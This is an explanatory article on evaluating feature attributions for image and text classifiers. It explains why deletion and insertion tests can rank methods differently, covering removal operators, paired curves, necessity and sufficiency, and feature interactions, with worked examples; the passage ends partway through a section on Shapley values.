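# Why deletion and insertion tests rank feature attribution methods differently

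## What are deletion and insertion curves, and what does it mean for them to disagree?

Deletion and insertion curves are two standard tests of feature attributions, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a machine learning model's output. A deletion curve shows how the output falls as an evaluator removes the highest-scoring parts of the input step by step. An insertion curve shows how the output rises as the evaluator adds the highest-scoring parts to a blank input. Researchers use both tests to rank attribution methods, mostly on image classifiers, and the two tests can rank the same methods differently.

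### Feature attributions

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x and returns a score for each class, such as the probability that the picture shows a goldfish. In a neural network, that score comes from a long chain of arithmetic, and the number alone doesn't show which pixels mattered. A feature attribution is an attempt to supply that information. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as a vector that distributes credit or blame for one prediction among the input features. The features can be single pixels, patches of neighbouring pixels (superpixels) or, in text, words. The attribution values form a heatmap when laid over an image.

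Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) describe a typical use of a heatmap in *RISE*. ResNet50, a common image network, detected a cow in a photograph of several sheep. Their heatmap for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and they suspected that the training data contained few black sheep.

Dozens of methods produce such scores. Three widely used ones work as follows. Saliency takes the gradient of the class score at each pixel and keeps its size, so a pixel scores high if a tiny change to it would move the output a lot. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced, starts from the output score and shares it out backwards through the network, layer by layer, keeping the total constant until all of it sits on the pixels. Integrated gradients (IG)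 averages the gradient along a path from a reference image, often plain black, to the real one, and multiplies the result by the difference between the two images. Benchmarks often include several others:

| Method | Score of a feature |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | Drop in the class score when a grey patch covers the feature |
| LIME | Weight of the feature in a simple linear model that imitates the classifier near this input |
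| RISE | Average class score over random masks that leave the feature visible |
| Shapley values (SHAP approximates them) | Average change in the score from adding the feature, over all sets of other features |
| SmoothGrad | Average gradient over many noisy copies of the input |
| Input × gradient | Feature value times gradient |
| DeepLIFT | Share of the output's difference from a reference output, passed back layer by layer |
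| Grad-CAM | Activation of a late convolutional layer at that place, with gradients as weights |

### Why evaluators do not check against the right answer

These methods give different heatmaps for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. Someone choosing between these heatmaps has no correct one to check them against. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), Samek, Montavon and colleagues point out that an expert could write down the true explanation only by already understanding how the network decides.

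Comparing a heatmap with a person's outline of the object tests whether the heatmap agrees with the person. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the network relies partly on the road, a heatmap that marks the road is correct, but comparing it with a box around the car penalises it. Bach and colleagues found something similar in handwritten digits. A 4 differs from a 9 by the open gap at its top, so blank pixels in the gap are strong evidence for "4" and deserve high scores, although they lie outside the digit.

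So evaluators go back to the model. If a region mattered to the score, the score should change when the region goes.

### Removing a feature

A classifier built for images of 224 by 224 pixels needs a value at all 50,176 positions, so an evaluator who removes a pixel must replace its value. The rule for choosing the replacement is the removal operator, which papers also call the baseline, the imputer or the occlusion strategy. It might replace the removed pixels with black, the average colour of the dataset, a blurred version of the same region, random noise or part of another image. It might also use a generative model to fill in plausible content, which is known as inpainting.

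For a fixed removal operator, let N be the set of all features and S any subset of it. Then v(S) is the model's score for the class in question when the features in S keep their true values and the operator replaces the rest. The original image scores v(N), and an image made entirely of filler scores v(∅), which need not be zero. Petsiuk and colleagues use the class probability as the score, while Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, use the logit, the raw number before the network converts its outputs to probabilities.

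### Building the two curves

The evaluator sorts the features by attribution score, highest first. The deletion curve starts at v(N), the model's score on the full image. The evaluator replaces the top feature with filler, runs the model again and records the new score, then repeats this with the next feature until only filler is left. If the ranking is good, the features the model relied on most go first, so the curve drops steeply and the area under it is small.

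The insertion curve starts at v(∅), the score for the blank image. The evaluator restores the top-ranked feature, records the score, and repeats this with each next feature until the original image is complete. A good ranking makes the score rise early, so a larger area under the curve is better.

The area under the curve (AUC) is the mean of the recorded scores. With n features, and S_k for the k features that rank highest:

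deletion AUC = [v(N) + v(N without S_1) + … + v(∅)] / (n + 1)

insertion AUC = [v(∅) + v(S_1) + … + v(N)] / (n + 1)

Because an image has thousands of pixels, evaluators change a batch at each step. Gevaert and colleagues stop the deletion curve once 15% of the pixels are gone, because a heavily altered image is out-of-distribution (unlike anything in the training data), and the model's output on it may reflect the damage more than the missing information.

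A small case with invented numbers makes the procedure concrete. Cut a goldfish photograph into four patches: head, tail, water and gravel. Method A ranks them in that order. Method B puts the tail before the head and otherwise agrees. The model's scores at each step might be these:

| Patches changed | Deletion, A | Deletion, B | Insertion, A | Insertion, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
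| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| AUC | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The attribution scores affect the curves only by setting the order of the patches. A method that scores the four patches 10, 2, 1 and 0 gets the same curves as one that scores them 4, 3, 2 and 1, although the first heatmap shows a single dominant patch and the second a gradual decline. *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* treats this as a fault and proposes a score that also compares the size of the attributions with the model's response. Signs do matter, since they affect the order. LRP can give a pixel a negative score, meaning evidence against the class, which puts it at the bottom of the ranking. Ranking by absolute value would instead move strong evidence against the class to the top.

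### Where the tests came from

The procedure began as a demonstration on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Bach and colleagues had scaled the pixels from −1 for white to 1 for black, so they could "flip" a pixel by multiplying it by −1. They flipped pixels in 1,011 threes and 983 fours, starting with those that LRP scored highest. The model's score for the true digit fell fast, and many flips turned a three into an eight. The score fell slowly when they started with pixels whose LRP score was near zero. They already recognized that photographs would be harder, because a grey box hides a flower well enough but does little to hide a grey road or a koala's fur.

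Later the same year, several of the same researchers turned pixel flipping into a general benchmark in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015). They replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, most relevant first (MoRF), for 100 steps, or about 16% of the image. They reported the average drop from the original score, called the area over the curve. This equals v(N) minus the AUC over the same steps, so a large value corresponds to a small deletion AUC. On 5,040 images from each of three datasets, LRP scored better than saliency and an older method that runs the network's filters in reverse.

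Petsiuk and colleagues added insertion in 2018 and gave the two tests their current names. They used a different removal operator for each test, setting pixels to zero for deletion and starting from a heavily blurred copy of the image for insertion. They chose blurring because regions pasted onto a plain canvas have sharp edges that affect the classifier's output. For example, an oval region can be classified as a balloon.

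In their results, deletion and insertion ranked four attribution methods in the same order. On ResNet50 and ImageNet, the large photograph collection that most of these benchmarks use, RISE had a deletion AUC of 0.108 and an insertion AUC of 0.727, followed by LIME (0.122 and 0.694), Grad-CAM (0.123 and 0.677), and occlusion with a sliding window (0.142 and 0.662). The two rankings also matched on VGG16, another network. A reader could reasonably have concluded that deletion and insertion measure the same quantity.

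### What counts as a conflict

Two methods A and B are in conflict when, on the same model and data, A beats B on one curve and loses to it on the other. Because a lower AUC is better for deletion but worse for insertion, this means that one method has the lower AUC on both curves. If the curves also use different removal operators, as the original RISE pair does, the filler may cause the conflict. To attribute a conflict to the order, an evaluator has to keep the operator the same as well.

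The goldfish table contains one disagreement, in which methods A and B swap places. Method B is better on deletion, 0.30 against 0.34, and method A is better on insertion, 0.60 against 0.56. In this made-up model, the head alone gives a higher score than the tail alone, but removing the tail from the full picture lowers the score more than removing the head. No ordering of the two patches is therefore best on both tests.

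Published benchmarks contain such conflicts, sometimes with wide margins. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE scores better than ε-LRP, a variant of LRP with a small stabilising constant, on ImageNet insertion (0.50 against 0.28), but ε-LRP scores better on deletion (0.014 against 0.044). *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that different versions of pixel-perturbation tests, the most popular way to evaluate attributions on images, produce conflicting rankings.

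Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) open *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* with an example that ranks saliency, LRP and IG four times, once for each combination of two removal orders and two removal operators. The "train set" operator fills a removed superpixel with content from a random training image. The "diffusion" operator uses a generative model to inpaint the gap to match its surroundings. Instead of inserting features, they remove the least influential ones first, which produces the insertion curve in reverse if the operator is the same.

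| Place | Train set, deletion | Train set, insertion | Diffusion, deletion | Diffusion, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | IG | LRP | LRP | IG |
| 2 | LRP | Saliency | Saliency | LRP |
| 3 | Saliency | IG | IG | Saliency |

LRP ranks above saliency in all four columns, and only IG's position changes. With the train-set operator, IG ranks first on deletion and last on insertion; with the diffusion operator, this is reversed. The four columns therefore contain only two distinct rankings, and changing the operator has the same effect as switching between deletion and insertion.

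The table shows that the choice of set-up can change which method ranks higher. Blücher and colleagues note that researchers often use these tests to show that a new attribution method is superior, and that for practical reasons they tend to run a single set-up. A researcher could argue for IG by reporting train-set deletion or diffusion insertion, or for LRP by reporting either of the other two. The table gives ranks without scores, so it doesn't show how large the differences are. It is also an example chosen to open a paper, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

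## Which of the four possible curves are the same test?

An evaluator can delete features or insert them, starting from either end of the ranking, which gives four possible curves. Under a single removal operator, these amount to two tests, because inserting features in one order produces the same images, in reverse, as deleting them in the opposite order. Blücher and colleagues could therefore remove the least influential features first instead of inserting the most influential first.

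### Why the curves come in pairs

Inserting the k least relevant of n ranked features into a blank input gives those k their true values and leaves the n − k most relevant as filler. Deleting the n − k most relevant features from the full input produces the same input, so the model's score is the same in both cases, v(N without S_(n−k)).

This holds for every k from 0 to n, so LeRF insertion produces the same scores as MoRF deletion in reverse order. The AUC is a mean of these scores and doesn't depend on their order, so the two areas are equal. MoRF insertion and LeRF deletion match in the same way, because inserting the k most relevant features leaves S_k in place, and so does deleting the n − k least relevant.

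In the goldfish example, MoRF deletion under method A gave scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.1, 0.0 and 0.0. Inserting the patches in the opposite order (gravel, water, tail, head) gives the same scores in reverse, so both curves have an AUC of 0.34. Deleting the patches in this gravel-first order gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.0, which is method A's insertion curve in reverse, with the same AUC of 0.60.

| Curve | Features with true values after k steps | Better AUC | Same test as |
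|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF deletion (usually just "deletion") | All except the top k | Lower | LeRF insertion |
| LeRF insertion | The bottom k | Lower | MoRF deletion |
| MoRF insertion (usually just "insertion") | The top k | Higher | LeRF deletion |
| LeRF deletion | All except the bottom k | Higher | MoRF insertion |

MoRF deletion and LeRF insertion therefore cannot conflict if they use the same operator and run through the full set of steps. A paper that presents both as separate evidence reports one result twice. Running both can still help check the software, since any gap between the two areas must come from the implementation or from randomness in the filler.

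Only curves from different pairs can genuinely conflict. One test removes the top features and records the model's output on the rest, while the other records its output on the top features alone. For a given ranking, the two tests share only the full and blank inputs, so good results on one don't guarantee good results on the other.

*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) illustrates this with two heatmaps. In one, the high-scoring pixels are scattered across the image. Pixels share information, so the picture stays recognisable whether the evaluator removes the high-scoring ones or all the others. This heatmap does badly on deletion but can do well on insertion. In the other, the high-scoring pixels cover the important areas completely, and removing them leaves little for the model to recognise.

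Evaluations of text models often reduce each test to a single step. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the class probability after the evaluator removes the words an explanation selected, and sufficiency is the drop after the evaluator removes all the other words. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

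### When the paired curves differ

The proof assumes that v(S) is one fixed number for each set S and that both curves pass through the same sets. Common practice violates both assumptions.

The RISE tests break the first one, because they use zeros for deletion and a blurred canvas for insertion. *Supplementary material for "RISE"* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives pseudocode that runs both tests to the last pixel, so the curves differ only because of the operators. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (Brunke, Agrawal and George, 2021) describes the zeros as values after preprocessing. If preprocessing subtracts an average colour, as it does for many image networks, a zero pixel is grey, not black.

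Petsiuk and colleagues did not blur pixels in the deletion test because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings and from the coarse detail that survives the blur. For insertion, they noted that every method scored higher with a blurred canvas than with a constant one. The blurred canvas can also be less blank than the constant one. Brunke and colleagues warn that the amount of blur used for RISE can leave the probability of the original class far above zero, and they blur more heavily in their own experiments.

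RISE insertion is therefore the same test as LeRF deletion with blur, and RISE deletion is the same test as LeRF insertion with grey. Running LeRF insertion on the blurred canvas would not reproduce the published deletion scores. Using different operators for the two curves remains typical, according to *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026), which also uses the RISE pair. Some software keeps the test names but changes the operators. For example, the evaluation code in InterpretDL, a library for explaining neural networks, cites the RISE paper but fills with the grey value 127 in both tests, so its insertion scores are not comparable with those from the original procedure.

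Stopping early breaks the second assumption. Gevaert and colleagues define all four curves but state the identity only for curves that continue until every feature is masked. At their 15% cut-off, MoRF deletion uses images that retain at least 85% of their pixels, while LeRF insertion uses images that contain at most 15%, so the two tests share no inputs. Gevaert and colleagues therefore class MoRF deletion as a test of the top of the ranking and LeRF insertion as a test of the bottom. This distinction would make no sense for complete curves.

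In the goldfish example, the two tests give the same result with full curves but different results if the evaluator stops after one patch. At that point, MoRF deletion averages 0.80 for method A and 0.70 for method B, so B wins. LeRF insertion has added only the gravel, and both methods average 0.0.

Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, prefer the RISE procedure to the older 100-step version because RISE replaces every feature. The drawback is that heavily altered inputs then count towards the score. The documentation of Xplique, an explanation library from the research project DEEL, warns that the number of steps and the maximum share of altered features "may drastically change the score".

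Even complete MoRF deletion and LeRF insertion curves can differ if the batch size does not divide the number of features evenly. Suppose an evaluator changes ten features in batches of three. MoRF deletion leaves the lowest-ranked 10, 7, 4, 1 and 0 features in place, while LeRF insertion leaves the lowest-ranked 0, 3, 6, 9 and 10. Only the end points match. With batches of two or five, both tests would use the same sets of features.

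Ties have a similar effect. LIME often gives every pixel in a superpixel the same weight, and a program may break these ties by pixel position in the same direction for both the MoRF and LeRF sorts, so that one order isn't the exact reverse of the other. An evaluator can avoid this by sorting once and reversing the list to get the second order.

Paired curves can include different end points in their averages without changing how attribution methods rank. The formulas of Gevaert and colleagues start counting after the first change, so deletion leaves out the original image and insertion leaves out the blank one. For complete curves, the paired areas then differ by [v(N) − v(∅)]/n, which is the same for every attribution method.

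With random filler, v(S) varies from one draw to the next. If the evaluator draws new noise for each curve, MoRF deletion and LeRF insertion have the same expected area but usually not the same measured area. Brunke and colleagues similarly object that an earlier study by Tomsett and colleagues changed the noise image with every run, so the redrawing could have caused some of the apparent effect of the operator. v(S) is a fixed number again if the evaluator draws one noise image per photograph and reuses it for all curves and attribution methods.

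With inpainting, the fill may also depend on the steps that led to it. Suppose a program removes the fish's tail, paints in water, and then uses that painted water as context when it removes the head. A program that inserts features into a blank canvas doesn't have that painted water as context, so the two can reach the same set S with different pictures. The identity still holds if each program fills every gap from scratch using only the features in S. Blücher and colleagues define inpainting this way, as a draw that depends on the kept features, but their diffusion operator is random, so the pictures match only on average.

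### Reading the names in papers

Authors use the same terms for different curves. The VXAI catalogue of explanation metrics from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence calls insertion and deletion "functionally equivalent" once the order is switched. Many authors rely on this equivalence without stating it. Brunke and colleagues write "MoRF (= deletion) and LeRF (= insertion)", where both MoRF and LeRF refer to removing pixels. A reader who took "LeRF" to mean inserting the least relevant pixels first would mistake the LeRF column for the opposite test.

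Rong and colleagues also run LeRF as a removal test but explain it as insertion, where accuracy should rise quickly as the most influential features appear. The version that retrains the model after removal is called "Keep and Retrain". Hama and colleagues use "insertion" and "deletion" for two orders of the same operation, which starts at the real input and replaces its values with baseline values. Their insertion order begins with the replacements that should raise the prediction most, so it is LeRF deletion in the four-curve table.

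| Source | Name in the source | Equivalent curve | What the source reports | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petsiuk and colleagues | Deletion | MoRF deletion | Area under the curve | Lower |
| Petsiuk and colleagues | Insertion | MoRF insertion | Area under the curve | Higher |
| Brunke and colleagues | MoRF | MoRF deletion | Area over the curve | Higher |
| Brunke and colleagues | LeRF | LeRF deletion | Area under the curve | Higher |
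| Hama and colleagues | Deletion | MoRF deletion | Area between the curve and a straight line above it | Higher |
| Hama and colleagues | Insertion | LeRF deletion | Area between the curve and a straight line below it | Higher |
| Shanklin and colleagues | Comprehensiveness | One step of MoRF deletion | Drop in score | Higher |
| Shanklin and colleagues | Sufficiency | One step of LeRF deletion | Drop in score | Lower |

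A reader can classify an unfamiliar column, whatever its name, by checking which features still have their true values halfway along the curve. A high model score is good if they are the top half of the ranking, and a low score is good if they are the bottom half. The direction flips when the column reports a drop from the original score or an area over the curve. The reader also needs to know each column's operator and where its curve stops, because two columns with the same name can differ in both.

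This check resolves a puzzling claim by Møller and colleagues that insertion AUC equals 1 minus deletion AUC when both curves use the same operator. With the usual meaning of deletion, that would make conflicts impossible, but in the goldfish example method A has an insertion AUC of 0.60, while 1 minus its deletion AUC is 0.66. Their text describes removing features in order of decreasing relevance, but their formula keeps the top d − i of d features after i steps, so it removes the least relevant ones first. It then subtracts the result from 1. Apart from a small end-point term, the claim is therefore the ordinary identity between MoRF insertion and LeRF deletion with the scale reversed, and it places no limit on conflicts between MoRF insertion and MoRF deletion.

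The first preprint of Blücher and colleagues, from January 2024, has a similar inconsistency. Its third equation marks high scores as better when the most influential features come first (MIF) and low scores as better when the least influential come first (LIF). Its first figure reverses these directions. The equation is based on a sum over sets of leading features that stay in the image, so its labels fit insertion. The figure and the surrounding text concern removal, where a faithful ranking makes the MIF curve fall steeply and keeps the LIF curve high. Readers of the preprint should therefore follow the figure and treat a low MIF score and a high LIF score as good. The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* later that year, so anyone who copies the equation should note the version and check its labels against the figure.

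## What does each order measure about the model?

If a deletion curve drops early, the top features are necessary, meaning the output depends on them even when the rest of the input is present. If an insertion curve rises early, they are sufficient, meaning they produce the output without the rest. A set of features can have either property without the other, so the two tests can disagree even when both are run correctly with the same removal operator.

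### Necessity and sufficiency

*Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) distinguishes necessary features, whose removal changes a model's decision, from sufficient features, whose introduction changes it. If either of two lamps can light a room alone, each is sufficient for light but neither is necessary. A torch's battery and bulb are each necessary but not sufficient, because the torch needs both.

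In logic, necessity and sufficiency are converses, since "x is necessary for y" means the same as "y is sufficient for x". *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) points out that this doesn't hold for causes, because x can be a necessary cause of y without y being a sufficient cause of x. So an evaluator who has shown that some pixels are necessary for the output "goldfish" must still test whether they are sufficient.

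For a model with a numerical output, sufficiency and necessity come in degrees. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) calls a set S ε-sufficient if the model's average output stays within ε of the original when the features in S keep their values and a reference distribution supplies the others. With a fixed removal operator, v(S) must lie within ε of v(N). The paper also defines a stricter property, super-sufficiency, which requires every set containing S to be ε-sufficient. The two properties differ because adding a feature to S can move the score away from v(N) again. S is necessary to the extent that v(N without S) falls towards v(∅).

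*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures the necessity and sufficiency of single features. To measure necessity, it changes only one feature and counts how often the model's output changes. To measure sufficiency, it holds that feature fixed and varies all the others. These measurements resemble the first steps of a deletion curve and an insertion curve, respectively.

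Later steps in a deletion test measure the effect of removing a set of features, and a set can be necessary for the model's output even when no single feature in it is. Similarly, a room with two lamps stays lit if either one is switched off but goes dark if both are. A deletion curve can therefore stay flat for several steps and then drop sharply when the last of several interchangeable features is removed.

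Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, make a related distinction between soundness (the features an explanation marks are predictive) and completeness (it marks all the predictive features). Suppose either of two features is enough for the model to make its prediction. An explanation that marks only one of them is sound but incomplete. It would do well on insertion, because adding that feature restores the prediction, and badly on deletion, because the model can still use the other feature.

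### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency in text

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the correct answer. They call such a passage a rationale. To test whether a model really relied on a rationale T, they proposed the two single-step scores:

comprehensiveness = v(N) − v(N without T)

sufficiency = v(N) − v(T)

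A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means that removing the rationale lowered the model's predicted probability. A low sufficiency score is also good, because it means the rationale alone kept that probability close to its original value. When an attribution method ranks words instead of selecting a passage, the benchmark averages each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, so each average summarizes a coarse curve.

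The human rationales in ERASER show why the benchmark needs two scores. The people who marked the original film reviews may not have marked all the evidence. One passage of praise can be enough to classify a review as positive, but if the rest of the review contains more praise, a model can still classify it correctly without that passage. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected exhaustive rationales for part of the data. They also described how to measure faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation reflects what the model relied on, as an open question, and gave neither score priority.

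Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two scores can reverse a ranking by constructing an example. Their model has four on-off features and gives 20 to the full input and 0 to the blank one. Two explanations each name two of the features:

| Named features | Score with only these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without these | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 13 | 5 | 15 |
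| 3 and 4 | 6 | 14 | 1 | 19 |

Features 2 and 3 produce a higher score on their own than features 3 and 4 do, so the explanation that selects them ranks higher on sufficiency. The explanation that selects features 3 and 4 ranks higher on comprehensiveness because removing those features lowers the score more. Adding a feature never lowers the score in this model, so erratic behaviour can't be the cause of the reversal. Dividing every score by 20 turns the scores into probabilities without changing either ranking. The proof shows only that reversals are possible, not how often they occur in trained models, because its scores were constructed.

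Shanklin and colleagues don't regard the reversal as measurement error. A rationale is a list of words, which can be read as a claim that the prediction depends on these words or as a claim that these words are enough for the prediction. Each score tests one of those claims. They group insertion AUC with sufficiency and the area over the deletion curve with comprehensiveness. Which claim to test depends on what the explanation is for.

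One score can also change a lot while the other barely moves. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes an attempt to game both scores with an added procedure. On Evidence Inference, a dataset about clinical trials, the procedure raised the comprehensiveness of random explanations from 0.05 to 0.65. Their sufficiency, with the sign reversed so that higher is better, rose only from −0.21 to −0.15. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of its accuracy, stayed at 58.2. But on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, attention-based explanations improved on both scores.

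### When a conflict is possible

Elementary algebra shows when the two tests can disagree. Let T be the set of the top k features, and define

J(T) = [v(N) − v(N without T)] − [v(T) − v(∅)]

The first bracket is the drop in the score when T leaves the full input. The second is the rise when T enters the blank one. J(T) is therefore the amount by which T matters more in the presence of the other features than in their absence. It is negative for one of the two lamps, which makes no difference while the other is on, and positive for the battery, which does nothing without the bulb. Rearranging gives

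v(T) + v(N without T) = v(N) + v(∅) − J(T)

The left side is the insertion score after k steps plus the deletion score after k steps. Averaging over all steps gives

insertion AUC + deletion AUC = v(N) + v(∅) − (mean of J over the steps)

If the features' effects are additive, J is zero for every set, and the insertion and deletion AUCs have the same sum for every ranking. The two tests therefore always agree on such a model. A ranking whose insertion AUC is 0.05 higher than another's has a deletion AUC that is 0.05 lower, which is also better.

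For other models, write g for insertion AUC minus deletion AUC, and s for their sum. Insertion AUC is then (s + g)/2 and deletion AUC is (s − g)/2. Let Δg and Δs be the differences between methods A and B on these two quantities. Method A wins on insertion if Δs + Δg is positive, and on deletion if Δs − Δg is negative. The verdicts are opposite exactly when these two expressions have the same sign, which happens when

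|Δg| < |Δs|

When the two tests rank a pair of methods differently, the method with the larger s does better on insertion and worse on deletion. Blücher and colleagues call g the symmetric relevance gain (SRG) and propose it as a combined score.

In the goldfish example, g is 0.26 for both methods, while s is 0.94 for method A and 0.86 for method B. Because g is equal, any difference in s is enough to make the two tests conflict. The difference here comes from the patch each method ranks first. Adding the head to the blank image raises the score by 0.4, but removing it from the full image lowers the score by only 0.2, so J is −0.2. Adding the tail raises the score by 0.2 and removing it lowers the score by 0.4, so J is +0.2.

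The same check works on published areas. In the survey results on ImageNet, RISE and ε-LRP differ by 0.19 in g and by 0.25 in s, so the two tests rank them differently. The condition on g and s is arithmetic, so it holds for any two pairs of areas. But explaining s through J also requires both curves to use the same removal operator, because otherwise v is a different function in each curve.

### Redundant features and features that need each other

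A model with three features is enough to show that sometimes no ranking is best on both tests. Suppose the score is 0.6 if feature a1 or feature a2 is present, plus 0.4 if feature b is present. The features a1 and a2 are redundant, like two sentences of a review that make the same point. Swapping a1 and a2 changes nothing, so only three orders need checking:

| Order | Deletion scores | Deletion AUC | Insertion scores | Insertion AUC |
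|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, a1, a2 | 1.0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.0 | 0.55 | 0.0, 0.4, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.60 |
| a1, b, a2 | 1.0, 1.0, 0.6, 0.0 | 0.65 | 0.0, 0.6, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.65 |
| a1, a2, b | 1.0, 1.0, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.60 | 0.0, 0.6, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.55 |

The best deletion order starts with b, because removing a1 has no effect while a2 remains. The best insertion order starts with a1, which is worth more than b on a blank input, and then adds b, because a2 adds nothing once a1 is present. This insertion order is the worst of the three on deletion.

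The conflict also appears in the single-step scores for two-feature rationales. The pair a1 and b is perfectly sufficient, but removing it leaves a score of 0.6. Removing a1 and a2 leaves only 0.4, but those two features alone produce only 0.6. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (2024) describes a search for the subset with the highest combined necessity and sufficiency. In this example, searching over pairs requires a trade-off between necessity and sufficiency.

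Now replace "or" by "and", so that the model adds 0.6 only if both a1 and a2 are present:

| Order | Deletion scores | Deletion AUC | Insertion scores | Insertion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, a1, a2 | 1.0, 0.6, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.40 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.4, 1.0 | 0.45 |
| a1, b, a2 | 1.0, 0.4, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.35 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.4, 1.0 | 0.35 |
| a1, a2, b | 1.0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.45 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.40 |

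The two tests' rankings have swapped, so the order a1, b, a2 is now the best on deletion and the worst on insertion, while b, a1, a2 is the best on insertion. Removing a1 breaks the "and" in the same way that adding a1 satisfies the "or", so each deletion AUC in the second table equals 1 minus the insertion AUC for the same order in the first. The value of g for each order is the same in both models (0.05, 0 and −0.05).

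Neither test is stricter in general. How each test ranks attribution methods depends on whether the model can substitute one feature for another or requires several together, and a real image probably contains features of both kinds.

### How interactions enter the two areas

Hama, Mase and Owen extended this reasoning to any number of features. They start by splitting a model's score into contributions from single features and groups of features. A single feature's contribution is the change in score when it alone is added to the blank input. A pair's contribution is its joint effect minus the two features' separate effects, and a larger group's contribution is its joint effect minus the contributions of all the single features and smaller groups within it. In the "or" model, a1 and a2 contribute 0.6 each, b contributes 0.4, and the pair a1 and a2 contributes −0.6, because adding both raises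 the score no more than adding one.

When an evaluator adds features to a blank input, a group's contribution appears only once its last member has arrived. When the evaluator deletes features from the full input, that contribution disappears as soon as the first member goes. For a group u with contribution Δ_u, let first(u) and last(u) be the positions in the ranking of its highest-ranked and lowest-ranked members. The formulas of Hama and colleagues, restated for the mean over n + 1 steps, are

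insertion AUC = v(∅) + sum over groups of Δ_u × [n + 1 − last(u)] / (n + 1)

deletion AUC = v(∅) + sum over groups of Δ_u × first(u) / (n + 1)

For a group of one feature, first(u) and last(u) are the same position. For larger groups, adding the two formulas shows that s depends on the distance last(u) − first(u). The mean of J is the sum over groups of Δ_u times this distance, divided by n + 1. Rankings therefore conflict because of how far apart they place interacting features.

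A ranking that spreads redundant features out has a higher s than one that keeps them together. If the two rankings are otherwise about equally good, the spread-out one scores better on insertion and worse on deletion. Spreading features out has the opposite effect when they work only in combination. The scattered heatmap in *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* scores badly on deletion because it spreads redundant pixels out.

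A random ranking has an expected g of zero however the features interact, as Hama and colleagues also show, because the first k features in a random order and the last k are equally random sets. Neither area alone has this property once features interact. In one experiment, they measured the area between each curve and a straight line joining its ends, with signs chosen so that larger is better on both tests. Random orders scored 3.8 on insertion and −3.8 on deletion, so insertion alone would have made a random ranking look informative.

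That experiment used measurements of electron collisions at CERN. The model predicted a physical quantity, the invariant mass, from 16 features, and the evaluators replaced the features of one collision with those of a reference collision. If the model were additive, the insertion and deletion areas would be identical for every input. The correlation between them across 2,000 inputs shows how far the model departs from that:

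| Reference input | Correlation, Kernel SHAP | Correlation, IG |
|---|---|---|
| A similar collision with a very different prediction | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| The average of all features | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| A randomly chosen collision | −0.28 | −0.30 |

With random references, inputs that scored well on one test tended to score badly on the other. Hama and colleagues give two reasons for the difference between the areas. Predicted masses are never negative but can be very large, which leaves more room above the straight line than below it. Mixing the features of unrelated collisions can also create inputs unlike any real collision. For one pair, the insertion area exceeded 150 GeV, although the masses in the dataset range from 2 to 110 GeV.

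These correlations compare inputs, but the two tests also ranked attribution methods differently. With random references, IG scored better than DeepLIFT on insertion (28.4 against 26.7) and worse on deletion (10.6 against 11.5). Each gap is only about two to two and a half standard errors if we treat the four averages as independent, so the reversal is modest.

### Which orders attribution methods produce

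Many attribution methods use the same v as the tests, which might suggest that each test has a natural winner. Blücher and colleagues describe three ways to score a feature. PredDiff removes only that feature from the full input and measures the effect. ArchAttribute adds only that feature to a fully occluded input. Shapley values average the feature's effect over all sets of other features:

φ_i = sum over sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

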